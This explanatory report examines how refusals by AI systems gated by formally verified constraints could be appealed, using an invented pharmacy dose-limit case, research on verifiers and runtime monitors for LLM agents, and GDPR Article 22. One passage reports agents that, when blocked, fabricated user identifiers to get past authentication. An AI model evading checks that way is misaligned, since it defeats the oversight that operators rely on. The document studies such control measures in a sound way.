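# Appealing refusals by AI systems with formally verified constraints

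## What a verified constraint is and what its refusal means

A formally verified constraint is a rule for an AI system that engineers have written in mathematical language so that a program can prove whether an action complies with it. Some researchers want powerful AI systems to act only when there is a proof that the action complies, and to refuse otherwise. The rule is meant to protect people, but a refusal can also hurt them, for example when a pharmacy withholds a drug or a utility leaves a house without power because of a formula the person affected has never seen. Institutions usually deal with wrong decisions by hearing appeals. Here, an appeal has to allow for the possibility that the proof is correct and the decision is still wrong. Nobody yet runs such a system in full, so most of the evidence about appeals comes from other automated decisions, in hospital software, access control,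 insurance and content moderation, and it applies only in part.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

The fullest statement of the idea is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by seventeen researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It argues that testing can find bad behaviour in an AI system, but a clean test run does not show that none is left. For systems that could do serious damage, the paper calls for developers to supply a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a specification and a verifier.

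The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. Given a state of the world and an action, it returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. A set is more useful than a single distribution for things nobody can honestly assign a probability to, such as what people will do. The modeller lists the possible behaviours, and the specification has to hold for every one. Where the model has to be simplified, Dalrymple and colleagues want it to err towards including too much.

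The specification is the formal statement of which effects or actions are acceptable. It may forbid something outright or cap the probability of a harm. Ideally, they write, collective deliberation would settle how much risk to accept. "Harm" is hard to define in logic, so a specification may instead use a conservative condition that is sufficient for safety but not necessary for it. Much of the trouble with refusals arises because such a condition can also rule out safe actions.

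The verifier is the program that checks whether a proposed action meets the specification, given the world model. At its best it produces a proof certificate, a formal argument that a much smaller program of a few hundred lines can check, even if finding the proof took a great deal of computation. People therefore don't need to trust the AI system or understand how it found its answer. When a full proof is out of reach, the verifier may produce a weaker guarantee, such as an upper bound on the probability of breaking the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for a person to read), and think that strong guarantees need level 8 or higher.

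A certificate proves safety only within the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37%. Bounds this low give designers a reason to use more cautious models and specifications, which lead to more refusals.

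In this architecture, a gate lets an output of the AI system reach the world only after the verifier has approved it. A refusal occurs when the gate blocks a proposed action. The proposal also allows developers to verify the system's whole policy once, before deployment. A pharmacy agent verified this way would never propose a forbidden dose, so there would be no blocked order to point to. Checks at run time do produce an event with a date and a specific action, and an appeal needs something like that to start from.

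### One order at the gate

In an invented case, a hospital runs an AI agent in its pharmacy, and the specification lets the agent dispense at most 90 mg of drug X a day per patient. A doctor orders 120 mg a day for a newly admitted patient who has long tolerated that dose, and the gate refuses the order.

The agent turns the doctor's order into a proposed action, dispensing 120 mg of drug X to this patient today. The gate holds the action and passes it to the verifier with the current state, which includes how much of the drug the patient has already received that day. If *d* is that amount and *a* is the proposed amount, the specification requires *d* + *a* ≤ 90.

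A verifier commonly searches the situations that the world model allows for one in which the action would break the specification. *LLM2Cert* (2026), a system in which language models draft certificates and separate tools check them, works this way. If the search proves that no violating case exists, the condition holds, the action is proved acceptable, and the gate lets it through. If the search finds a violating case, that case is a counterexample, and the verifier has refuted the action. The verifier refutes the pharmacy order because, even though the patient has had nothing yet today, the order would bring the total to 120 mg, which exceeds the limit of 90 mg.

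The search can also end without an answer. Many verifiers rely on an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once, and these solvers sometimes stop without deciding. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains language models to use a solver, limits each run to 30 seconds and 256 megabytes of memory and records the result as satisfiable, unsatisfiable or unknown. A daily dose limit is too simple to cause an unknown result. But if the hospital had instead limited the concentration of drug X in the blood, and the world model had to cover every plausible level of kidney function, the verifier might well run out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample.

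Limits on probability can also leave an action undecided. If the specification tolerates a 0.1% chance of harm, and the verifier has only narrowed the chance to between 0.02% and 0.4% by the deadline, the action could fall on either side of the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for verifiers that never finish and instead keep improving their estimates. Somebody then has to choose when to stop, and that choice will determine the outcome for some patients.

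A gate that allows only actions proven to satisfy a constraint must refuse undecided actions as well as proven violations. An exception for undecided actions would remove the guarantee of a proof from the actions that are hardest to analyse. Engineers call this design fail-closed. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) analyses the fail-open alternative, in which the system runs whatever the gate does not explicitly reject. When a language model invents a tool that does not exist, a fail-open system attempts the call because the gate had no basis for rejecting it.

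So a doctor can get the same refusal whether the order was refuted because it breaks a rule or was left undecided. An undecided order may have been refused only because the computer was too slow to finish the check.

The system also has to do something after it refuses. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a safety-critical system often cannot just stop, since switching off the controller of a moving car is itself dangerous, and they ask for a trustworthy backup that brings the system to a safe state. They are discussing the loss of the main controller, but one blocked action raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The pharmacy could dispense nothing, which leaves the patient without the drug, or dispense 90 mg, which is three quarters of the usual dose. It could also hand the order to a human pharmacist, which takes time.

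A specification can easily miss these harms. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme, Ammann gives the example of a specification that caps the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. This is a sensible way to stop an AI system from making things worse, but it makes inaction the baseline, so any harm to the patient from a missed dose counts as zero.

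### How a correct proof blocks a safe action

A false refusal blocks an action that should have gone ahead, given the constraint's purpose. This can happen even when the proof is correct, and set notation shows why.

Let *G* be the actions that the purpose of the constraint would allow, *M* the actions that meet the specification given the world model, and *P* the actions that the verifier can prove meet it in the time available. A sound verifier proves only what is true, so *P* lies inside *M*. If the specification and the world model are conservative enough, *M* lies inside *G*. The gate allows only actions in *P*, so it falsely refuses every action in *G* but outside *P*. Some of these actions fail the specification (*G* \ *M*), and the others meet it but the verifier doesn't find a proof in time (*M* \ *P*).

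The safety guarantee is that *P* lies inside *G*. It does not limit how much of *G* lies outside *P*, so a gate that refused every order in the hospital would satisfy it.

The 120 mg order may well belong to *G* \ *M*, because the limit exists to prevent overdoses and 120 mg is this patient's usual dose. The arithmetic in the refutation is correct, but it is less certain that the refusal is false. Although long tolerance is good evidence that the dose is safe, the illness that brought the patient into hospital could have changed how the body handles the drug. The proof doesn't cover that possibility, so someone with medical knowledge would have to assess it.

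Cautious world models also cause false refusals. Suppose the pharmacy's model had to allow for tablets that patients bring from home. An order for 60 mg could then fail because the patient might have another 40 mg in a handbag, making 100 mg in total. The verifier would report this as a counterexample even if the handbag were empty.

*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) puts the general point in terms of stages. When a language model works with a solver, it first turns a question into logic, the solver then decides the logical question, and the model finally puts the result into words. The solver makes only the middle stage trustworthy. In the hospital, the first stage was the moment at which somebody turned "do not give overdoses" into "no more than 90 mg a day", and no certificate covers that step. Ammann expects trust to concentrate there as verification scales up,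 on the specifications and the assumptions around them. (Verified software can contain faults too, which is a separate ground for challenge.)

### What exists in 2026

No one has built the full architecture for an agent that does general work. Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme funded by ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, set out to do something close to this but has since changed course. According to Ammann, who now directs it, the programme originally hoped, in early 2024, to build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through verifiable "gatekeeper" frameworks. ARIA later called off the selection of a team to develop the machine-learning side. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple, then the director, explained that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, and that he thought many of the capabilities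 the team was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. The £18m set aside for that work went to tools for modelling and proof.

ARIA has since dropped more of the original plan. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, a planned second phase of applications in cyber-physical systems, where software controls physical equipment, will not go ahead. ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22m, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. In an earlier call, it sought organisations to use "gatekeeper AI" in energy networks or clinical trials. The call that opened in September 2026 is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, according to the programme's funding page. The theory teams on the programme's list of funded projects are still defining the languages for writing world models, specifications and certificates.

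Ammann considers a timely international consensus on the gatekeeper workflow less likely than before, and the programme ends in late 2027. She still describes a possible later application that would combine a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller under one certificate, and she lists medical-device controllers and triage workflows among the domains that might follow. Contestability is one of the questions she leaves open. So far, the programme's applications are mostly proofs about pieces of software, which are still far from a gate in front of an agent that handles patients' drugs.

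Developers can now try a rule engine that sits between a language-model agent and its tools. The agent issues a tool call to run a program, send a message or change a record, and the engine checks each call against a policy. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement for such agents and judged this kind of runtime monitoring the most mature way of enforcing rules. In AgentSpec, developers write rules in a small dedicated language, and the engine blocks an action when it triggers a rule. AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents, with milliseconds of overhead per rule. VeriGuard is closer to the 2024 proposal because it proves properties of a policy in advance and then uses the policy as a monitor. *ToolGate* (2026) attaches a contract to each tool, with one condition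 that must hold before the call and another that the result must meet.

Agent-C covers rules about the order of actions, such as authenticating a user before reading the user's data. It runs a solver while the language model is still writing the call, and steers the model towards a compliant one. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and task utility from 66.1% to 70.6%. This is generally better than a bare refusal, but it might be worse for the patient on 120 mg, because an engine of this type could change the order to a compliant 90 mg without anyone seeing a refusal. In *Sapien* (2026), a language model writes a new policy for each task. Denials go back to the agent so that it can correct itself, and the user does not receive them, because the designers do not want to shift the work of enforcement onto people.

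All of these fall well short of the full proposal. Their rules mostly concern calls and sequences of calls, whereas the proposal concerns consequences. Dalrymple and colleagues note that without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs. Such a verifier cannot check whether a dose harms a patient. Dantas and colleagues found that runtime monitors provide guarantees only for single steps or short stretches, and that no system gives a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task. No approach combined soundness, completeness, scalability, a faithful link to meaning and preserved usefulness. Of these, completeness matters most to a person who has been refused, because an incomplete verifier fails to verify some actions that do meet the rule.

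The specifications are another weak point. On one benchmark of planning problems, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations from English into a formal language were well formed, but only 24.8% had the same meaning as the English. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. These rates may be a poor guide to current systems, since GPT-4o is an old model and planning problems are not dose limits. The type of error is still worrying, because a verifier will prove things about a rule even if nobody intended that rule.

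Dantas and colleagues also report a study of customer-service-style agents in which up to 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents tried other unsafe routes, such as making up user identifiers to get past authentication. This is one study, and the reviewers gave seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty. Still, the result casts some doubt on returning a denial to the agent and trusting it to do better.

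Experience with rule engines will help with some appeals more than others. When an engine blocks a request because a rule matches, the result is something like a refutation, and a person can name and dispute the rule. Such an engine has no real equivalent of the undecided result.

### Who bears a refusal

The doctor in the example is the requester, the person who asked for the action. The hospital is the operator, which runs the system and is accountable for it, even if an outside company wrote the specification. The patient is an affected person, meaning anyone who bears the consequences of a refusal, whether or not they made the request. In this case the patient goes without the drug, despite having asked the agent for nothing and perhaps not knowing that it exists.

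Sometimes the requester and the affected person are the same, as when someone asks an agent to move their own money. The patient's position is harder, but the order includes the patient's name, so the hospital knows whom the refusal affected. Other affected people appear in no record. If the gate blocks a switching operation by an agent that manages a power network, the households that remain without power are affected persons, but the blocked action may mention only a substation.

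Dalrymple and colleagues see an advantage in making assumptions explicit, because regulators and society at large can then dispute them. Such challenges are collective and concern the whole specification, while the patient has one blocked order and needs an answer today. Contestation means arguing that a refusal was wrong and that somebody should reverse it, whereas recourse means changing one's own situation to satisfy the rule, which for this patient would mean coming down to 90 mg.

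## The grounds on which a refusal can be challenged

To contest the refusal of the 120 mg order, the patient or the doctor has to say what was wrong with it. The gate correctly compared 120 with 90, so there is little point in challenging the proof. The error could still be in the hospital's record of the patient, the agent's reading of the order, the world model, the 90 mg limit or the verification software. Each kind of error requires different evidence, and usually a different person has to correct it.

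### When a decision is contestable

Most of the theory concerns statistical predictions, such as a bank's forecast of whether an applicant will repay a loan. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define two ways in which such a decision can be wrong. A decision is normatively correct if the bank lends to an applicant who would repay or refuses one who would not, and normatively contestable otherwise. Since the bank cannot observe this in advance, it estimates the probability of repayment from recorded features such as income, and lends if the estimate is above a threshold that reflects how much risk it accepts. A decision is epistemically correct if the bank would have made the same one using the true probability of repayment given the applicant's true features, and epistemically contestable otherwise.

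A refusal can be epistemically correct but normatively incorrect. Suppose a bank lends only to applicants whose probability of repaying is above 80%. Refusing an applicant whose true probability is 60% is epistemically correct, but it is normatively incorrect if that applicant would have repaid.

Freiesleben and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence as grounds for reversal. The first is an incorrect feature value, such as a court judgment against somebody else with the same name. The second is overruling evidence, a relevant fact the system never considered, such as dated drafts from a student accused of cheating on an essay. The third is predictive multiplicity. Developers could have trained many equally good models on the same data, and those models can disagree about one person. If 30 out of 100 models would approve a loan and 70 would refuse it, at least 30 are wrong about this applicant,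 whichever answer is right. A bank that picked one of the 100 more or less arbitrarily therefore had at least a 30% chance of picking one that was wrong.

The usual methods for explaining a model's output provide weaker grounds for a challenge. A counterfactual explanation names a small change in the applicant's features that would have flipped the decision. An applicant who finds the change absurdly small may conclude that the bank made a mistake. If people that similar should get the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be approving the slightly different applicant rather than refusing her. The same problem affects Anchors, a method that looks for conditions sufficient to fix the decision in similar cases. LIME, which estimates how each feature pushes the prediction up or down locally, can show only that a predicted probability for some similar case is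 wrong, which might not change any decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove these results on the generous assumption that the applicant's intuitions are correct. They conclude that an error in a similar case is not enough to overturn the applicant's refusal, because most models are wrong somewhere.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as the provision of information that someone can use as a basis for demanding that an institution revoke a decision. They deliberately limit the definition to one past decision about one person, and treat whether the institution should use the system at all as a separate question. They also distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn the decision, and they adopt the lower standard, a serious possibility of error. This distinction would be useful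 in the hospital, where a patient who says "I have taken 120 mg for years" has given enough reason for a review, but releasing the drug should require a prescribing record.

The narrow definition leaves out that, for a gate, a successful challenge to one refusal can also be evidence against the rule. If the specification lacks an exception for tolerant patients, the next such patient's order will fail in the same way even after one refusal is reversed.

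### What carries over to logical rules

Normative contestability carries over well and corresponds to a false refusal. In the pharmacy, the unobservable fact is whether 120 mg would harm this patient. Epistemic contestability needs some adapting, because a dose limit contains no probabilities. The nearest equivalent is whether the gate did what the specification requires, given the true facts. The refusal was correct by that standard, so the patient has to challenge it on normative grounds.

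Evidence that the facts were wrong is, if anything, stronger against a gate than against a statistical model. When a hospital corrects an input, the verifier's new verdict follows from the specification, whereas a bank's model may still give a wrong estimate after a feature is corrected, so Freiesleben and colleagues have to assume that the model is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend "what-if" access, which lets people try the system on alternative inputs, and Huang and Grote recommend a limited number of queries that the person chooses. Either would be easy to provide for a simple dose check. The limit matters because, as Huang and Grote warn, queries can leak private information and help people game the system. Somebody with unlimited attempts at a pharmacy gate could find out which false statement gets an order through.

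The patient's history of tolerance is overruling evidence, which a human decision maker can handle better than the gate can. The formula *d* + *a* ≤ 90 has no variable for tolerance, so no evidence about tolerance can change the result, and someone outside the gate has to weigh it. Freiesleben and colleagues show that, with ideal predictors, considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. That is only partly reassuring for a safety gate, because this measure gives wrong approvals and wrong refusals equal weight.

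Predictive multiplicity is mostly not a ground for challenging these refusals, because two sound verifiers cannot reach opposite verdicts on the same question. If one finds a proof and the other runs out of time, the proof settles the matter. The world model can still contain disagreement, but this works against the patient. If one of ten plausible accounts of kidney function predicts an overdose, the gate refuses, because the specification has to hold for all ten. The patient then has to show that the account predicting an overdose does not apply.

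The argument about errors "somewhere nearby" is somewhat weaker here, because "120 is more than 90" explains the refusal exactly rather than by local approximation. But an odd result in a similar case still proves nothing about the case under appeal. The gate would allow 90 mg and block 91 mg, and any limit produces a pair like that. It is also true that an order for 90 mg would have gone through, but this helps only a patient who is willing to take 90 mg.

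### Finding the fault

A reviewer can locate a fault by changing one component, keeping the others fixed and running the check again.

The easiest ground to start with is an error in the facts. Suppose the record shows that a patient has already had 40 mg today, and the gate refuses another 60 mg, but a nurse had returned the earlier dose unopened. If the order passes when the reviewer changes *d* from 40 to 0, the error in the record caused the refusal. The patient can say that the dose never arrived, and ward staff can confirm this from the drug cupboard log and correct the record without changing the specification. Huang and Grote describe a bank that refuses a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for an applicant. A counterfactual explanation would expose the error only if it happened to mention that ratio, so they think it is simpler for the bank to show people the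 data it holds and ask whether the data are correct. A hospital could likewise show patients their records and ask them to check for errors.

The next ground is that the agent mistranslated the order into a formal action. For example, a doctor who writes 120 mg to cover two days wants 60 mg a day, but the agent might propose giving all 120 mg today. To test for this, the reviewer puts the formal action back into ordinary words and asks the doctor whether it matches the order. The reviewer should use a fixed template to do this, because a language model might repeat its original misreading. The main evidence is the original order, which the patient may never have seen. The doctor can enter the order again, but if the misreading recurs, the agent's developer has to deal with it.

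A world model can be at fault because it includes situations that cannot arise for this patient, such as the tablets in the empty handbag. The reviewer checks whether the situation in the counterexample is possible for this patient. A nurse's list of belongings could rule out the tablets, and a blood test could rule out failing kidneys. Showing that the situation is unlikely is not enough, because the modellers included unlikely situations on purpose. Changing the model is a job for the modellers and a clinical pharmacologist, but ward staff can enter a missing fact ("no tablets from home") if the model already has a place for it.

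If none of these challenges succeeds, the specification itself may be at fault. The test is whether the order would defeat the purpose of the rule. In a similar example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets tend to be low in iron. Yaojun has thalassaemia, which in their example means that he has too much iron, so the reason behind the prediction does not apply to him. Similarly, the patient on 120 mg can argue that the dose is dangerous for most people but not for someone used to it. Earlier prescriptions or a specialist's letter would support this. A clinician might grant an override today, and the owner of the specification would have to consider an amendment.

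Verifiers can also fail. If the verifier stopped without reaching a verdict, the reviewer can allow more time or try another solver, and a small independent checker can confirm any proof that results. If the reviewer suspects a defect, they can test the verifier on actions whose correct verdicts are already known. The patient can do little except ask for the log, because the hospital and its supplier hold all the evidence.

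Testing the components one at a time can miss a combination of faults. Suppose the limit is 90 mg and the order is for 60 mg. The record wrongly shows 50 mg already given, and the model allows for 40 mg from home although the patient brought none. Correcting only the record leaves a total of 100 mg, and correcting only the model leaves 110 mg, so the gate refuses both times. With both corrections the total is 60 mg and the order passes. A reviewer who tested only one correction at a time would wrongly blame the limit.

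### Bugs in verified software

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers and come with machine-checked proofs. The team read the code, wrote test cases and simulated problems such as duplicated network messages and disk errors. In more than eight months, they found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. They found none in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right and which the proofs covered.

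For someone challenging a refusal, knowing where the bugs were is more useful than knowing how many there were. Chapar's servers accepted duplicate messages and applied the same update again. If a pharmacy gate had a similar fault and counted a 40 mg dose twice, it would record 80 mg and refuse a further 40 mg. The error would look like a wrong fact, but correcting the record would not stop it from happening again. Nine of the eleven shim bugs made servers crash or hang, and a fail-closed gate that crashes refuses the request.

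One tool bug stopped IronFleet's prover from running at all, because the package contained incompatible libraries. Another made the build tool miss the prover's crash and report success for any program, including one that asserted a falsehood. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that verifiers report an error whenever something goes wrong. This is sensible for safety, but at a gate it would turn some hidden wrong approvals into refusals, including refusals of safe actions. Appeals will mainly reveal the bugs that cause refusals, since people whose orders went through have little reason to appeal.

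One of the specification bugs led to a disagreement. IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that removed duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about this and did not consider exactly-once execution part of the correctness property. They added a comment to the code. Reviewers of a drug limit should expect similar disagreements, since even specialists can disagree about whether a specification for servers is wrong.

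These were three research prototypes, and Fonseca and colleagues urge care in generalising from so few bugs. There is little newer evidence. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, which sells testing tools, describes faults in programs that follow Raft, a protocol whose core design has a formal model. The programs themselves had no proofs, so the case concerns the gap between a verified design and ordinary code.

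### Objections to the rule's values

Sometimes the rule works as its owners intended, but the patient disagrees with that intention. To tell this apart from a missing exception, a reviewer can ask the owners whether they would have wanted this order blocked if they had thought of it. If they say no, the specification lacks an exception; otherwise the dispute is about values, and a better medical record won't settle it. For example, the hospital might say it knows some patients tolerate 120 mg but would still rather undertreat their pain than risk one overdose, and the patient might reply that untreated pain is also a harm.

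Freiesleben and colleagues set such disputes aside by taking the decision maker's norms as given, though they acknowledge that a student could object to a school's rule against generative AI in exams, or to the risk of false accusations that the school accepts. Their framework therefore leaves out a lot when the decision is a formal rule, because a number like 90 mg combines an estimate of risk with a choice about how much risk to accept. Suppose the hospital chose it to keep the risk of a fatal overdose below one in 10,000. Someone appealing a refusal could challenge the estimate with evidence that the risk at 120 mg is also below that level, or challenge the choice by arguing that one in 10,000 is too strict.

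Patients can tell which argument they need only if they know the reason for the number. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision was made, from a justification, which gives reasons meant to make it acceptable. "120 is more than 90" fully explains a refusal but does not justify it. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) argues that people deciding whether to contest a decision need to know the system's purpose and values as well as its mechanism.

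A pharmacist on duty normally has no authority to change how much risk the hospital accepts. The objection should go to whoever does, such as the hospital's board or a regulator, and the reviewer should not close the case with "no error found".

Here is how each ground applies to the refusal of 120 mg.

| Ground | Test | Evidence | Who can repair it | Result for the 120 mg order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
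| Wrong facts | Correct the record and run the check again | Medication chart, drug cupboard log | Ward staff | Fails: the order exceeds 90 mg even if the patient has had nothing today |
| Faulty translation | Compare the formal action with the order | The original order, the doctor's account | The doctor for this order, the agent's developer for later ones | Fails, because the doctor did mean 120 mg a day |
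| Wrong world model | Ask whether the situation in the counterexample can arise | List of belongings, blood tests | The modelling team and a pharmacologist | Fails: the order alone exceeds the limit, whatever the model assumes about other tablets or kidneys |
| Specification too broad | Ask whether the order would defeat the limit's purpose | Earlier prescriptions, specialist's letter, tests for the present illness | A clinician by override, the specification's owner by amendment | The best ground, provided that the illness has not reduced the patient's tolerance |
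| Verifier defective or gave up | Use another verifier, more time or known cases | Logs held by the hospital | The software supplier | Fails: anyone can check the sum by hand |
| Wrong values | Ask the rule's owners whether they meant to block such orders | Reasons about pain, risk and consent | The hospital's board or a regulator | Arises only if the owners did mean to include tolerant patients |

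### Challenges as disputes over norms

Only one ground in the table immediately gives the patient a good case, and it requires an argument about the purpose of the limit. Some researchers have also tried to formalize such arguments. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) treats an appeal as a dialogue between the institution's representative and the person affected, who may challenge the input, the algorithm or the output. The paper lists seven types of argument, including factual errors, wrongly applied norms and misclassifications, such as treating adult children as dependants. A person can also appeal to values, other norms, similar cases or another way to achieve the same goal.

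Each argument has premises and a conclusion in a formal language that both sides have agreed on. In the pharmacy example, the hospital would first claim, without giving a reason, that the order should be refused. The patient would claim the opposite, and the hospital would then have to give its reason, that the order exceeds 90 mg a day. The patient could dispute that premise, but the hospital would produce the order, which is an input to the system, and Dignum and colleagues generally rank arguments from inputs as the strongest. The better reply is a competing argument, that a patient who has long tolerated 120 mg should receive it. The dialogue ends when one side has no strong enough answer left.

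The outcome then depends on whether tolerance outranks the limit. Dignum and colleagues say that an outside rule, such as an explicit exception, can settle this, or that the two sides can also argue about which is stronger. Their paper is a short proposal that mentions a prototype arbitrator but reports no trial with people challenging real decisions.

Algocate, an earlier system by Henin and Le Métayer (2021), also lets people contest a decision by reference to norms. Freiesleben and colleagues describe it as an interactive tool that generates evidence for and against a decision. They consider it hard to use in practice because it requires a complete logical statement of the norms and a ranking of arguments by strength.

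A gate removes only part of the first difficulty, because its existing formal specification covers only part of what Algocate needs. The specification defines which actions pass, but it omits the reasons for the 90 mg limit and the hospital's other duties, such as relieving pain. From the specification alone, Algocate would find support for refusing every correctly refuted order and never any evidence against refusing one. The hospital would also have to write down the norms behind the specification, although it would already have a formal vocabulary and its own side of the argument in logic.

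Ranking the arguments is harder. A gate doesn't need a ranking, because an action must meet every condition and no condition can outweigh another. If the hospital lets a ranking that puts tolerance above the limit control the gate, it in effect adds an exception to the specification without checking what else that exception allows. A more modest arrangement would have a human reviewer rank only the arguments raised in a case, and the ruling would apply only to that case until the specification's owner has considered it. This would not require a complete ranking in advance, but early appeals would be slow and reviewers might rank the same arguments differently.

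Neither framework offers much to someone whose order the verifier left undecided. The hospital can then defend the refusal only by saying that it allows nothing without a proof. Running the verifier for longer would help the patient more than debating norms.

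## When the law gives a right to human review

The patient on 120 mg has a good argument that the 90 mg limit is too broad, but it only helps if somebody has to consider it. In the European Union, the main law that can oblige an operator to do so is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions about people made solely by machines. The regulation's preamble gives online credit applications and automated recruitment as examples. Article 22 covers some refusals by a gate but not others, including some very harmful ones.

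### The tests in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions that rest "solely on automated processing" and have legal or "similarly significant" effects on them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three conditions: there must be a decision, a machine alone must take it, and the effects must be serious enough. A fourth condition follows from the scope of the GDPR, which covers only personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person.

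The EU Court of Justice reads "decision" broadly, so a court would probably treat most refusals by a gate as decisions. The result would probably be the same whether the gate refuted the order or ran out of time, since the patient goes without the drug either way.

It is harder to tell when a machine alone has made a decision. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in their 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, so a clerk who approves whatever the software recommends does not count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

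A recent case against Uber shows how a regulator applies this. According to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*, a law firm's summary, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €825m in August 2026. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* adds that the authority would have accepted human review if it could really have changed the outcome. Uber has appealed, so the reasoning may not survive, but if it does, it matters for gates in two ways. The authority treated temporary suspensions as decisions, so a hospital could not assume that a refusal falls outside Article 22 because it lasts only a day. The permanent deactivations followed from low ratings, which suggests that applying a rule as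 simple as a dose limit can be automated decision-making.

The personal data must concern the person who claims the right, whom the GDPR calls the data subject. A legal effect changes somebody's rights or contractual status, for example by refusing a social benefit. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but besides the preamble's two examples, the 2017 guidelines include decisions that affect access to health services.

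### Exceptions and safeguards

A decision that meets all four conditions does not automatically come with an appeal. The data protection authorities read Article 22 as prohibiting such decisions whether or not anyone complains, and the Court of Justice took the same view in 2023. An operator may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent.

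Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) requires the operator to provide at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express a view, and a way to contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, that law must contain its own safeguards. An automated decision that meets one of these three exceptions may use health data only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

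The reviewer need not be independent of the operator, and Article 22(3) has no test for when a challenge should succeed. The GDPR's general deadline for answering such requests is one month, which the operator can extend by two more in complex cases. That delay may be tolerable for a loan application, but it is too long for someone who needs a dose of medication the same night.

Article 22 also gives hospitals an incentive to have a competent pharmacist reconsider every refused order before the refusal becomes final, because the decision is then no longer solely automated and the patient loses the Article 22 right to contest it. Most patients would probably prefer this early review to a later right of appeal, provided that the pharmacist sometimes approves orders the gate refused. But if the pharmacist wrongly upholds a refusal, the patient would need some other law or a hospital policy to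 get a second opinion.

### Three refusals

The following three cases are invented. A bank's AI agent proposes to lend someone €8,000, but the specification caps debt payments at 40% of income and the bank's records put this applicant at 43%. A hospital's gate refuses a drug order for 120 mg. A chatbot declines to write code that exploits a known flaw, although the security researcher who asked for it has a client's permission to test the client's server.

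| Test | Loan | Pharmacy | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a decision? | Yes | Yes | Arguably |
| Does a machine alone take it? | Yes, unless bank staff weigh the refusal | Yes, unless a pharmacist with power to release the drug weighs it | Yes |
| Does it use the person's data? | Yes, income and debts | Yes, the order and the doses already given | Only marginally, if anyone who asked would get the same answer |
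| Are the effects serious enough? | Yes | Probably, if missing the dose causes harm | Usually not |
| Outcome | A right to contest, if the bank relies on contract or consent | Unlawful without a legal basis for using health data | No right under Article 22 |

The loan is close to the case the drafters had in mind. The bank would probably argue that the decision is necessary for entering into a contract, and the applicant could then demand human intervention. If the debt record is wrong, a member of staff can correct it and run the check again. If the applicant complains that the 40% cap is too strict, the bank has to hear the complaint but may keep the cap.

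In the pharmacy case, a human doctor took part by asking for the drug but had no say in the refusal, so the doctor's involvement should not take the case outside Article 22. The hospital then needs a ground for using health data. Consent is doubtful because the GDPR requires it to be freely given, and a patient who must accept the gate to get any medicine has little choice. The public-interest ground needs a basis in legislation. A hospital with neither ground would have to put a pharmacist in the process, so Article 22 would lead to human review before the refusal is final. The hospital could also argue that the refusal had no significant effect if the gate dispenses 90 mg at once and a pharmacist decides about the other 30 mg within an hour.

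The researcher would have difficulty claiming a right to human review, mainly because the refusal of one request has limited effects. It is annoying, but the researcher can usually write the code or find another tool. The claim would be stronger if the provider closed the researcher's account and this led to lost work, because the case would then resemble that of the Uber drivers.

### When the data are about someone else

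Article 22 protects the person whose data the machine used, who may not be the person the refusal harms. When a gate blocks a switching operation on a power network, it may have processed only substation voltages and loads. Households left without electricity suffer a serious effect, perhaps worse than that on someone refused a loan, but they have no claim under Article 22 because the gate used no data about them. They might have a claim if the operator had fed readings from the households' smart meters into the world model, though it seems arbitrary for their protection to depend on that.

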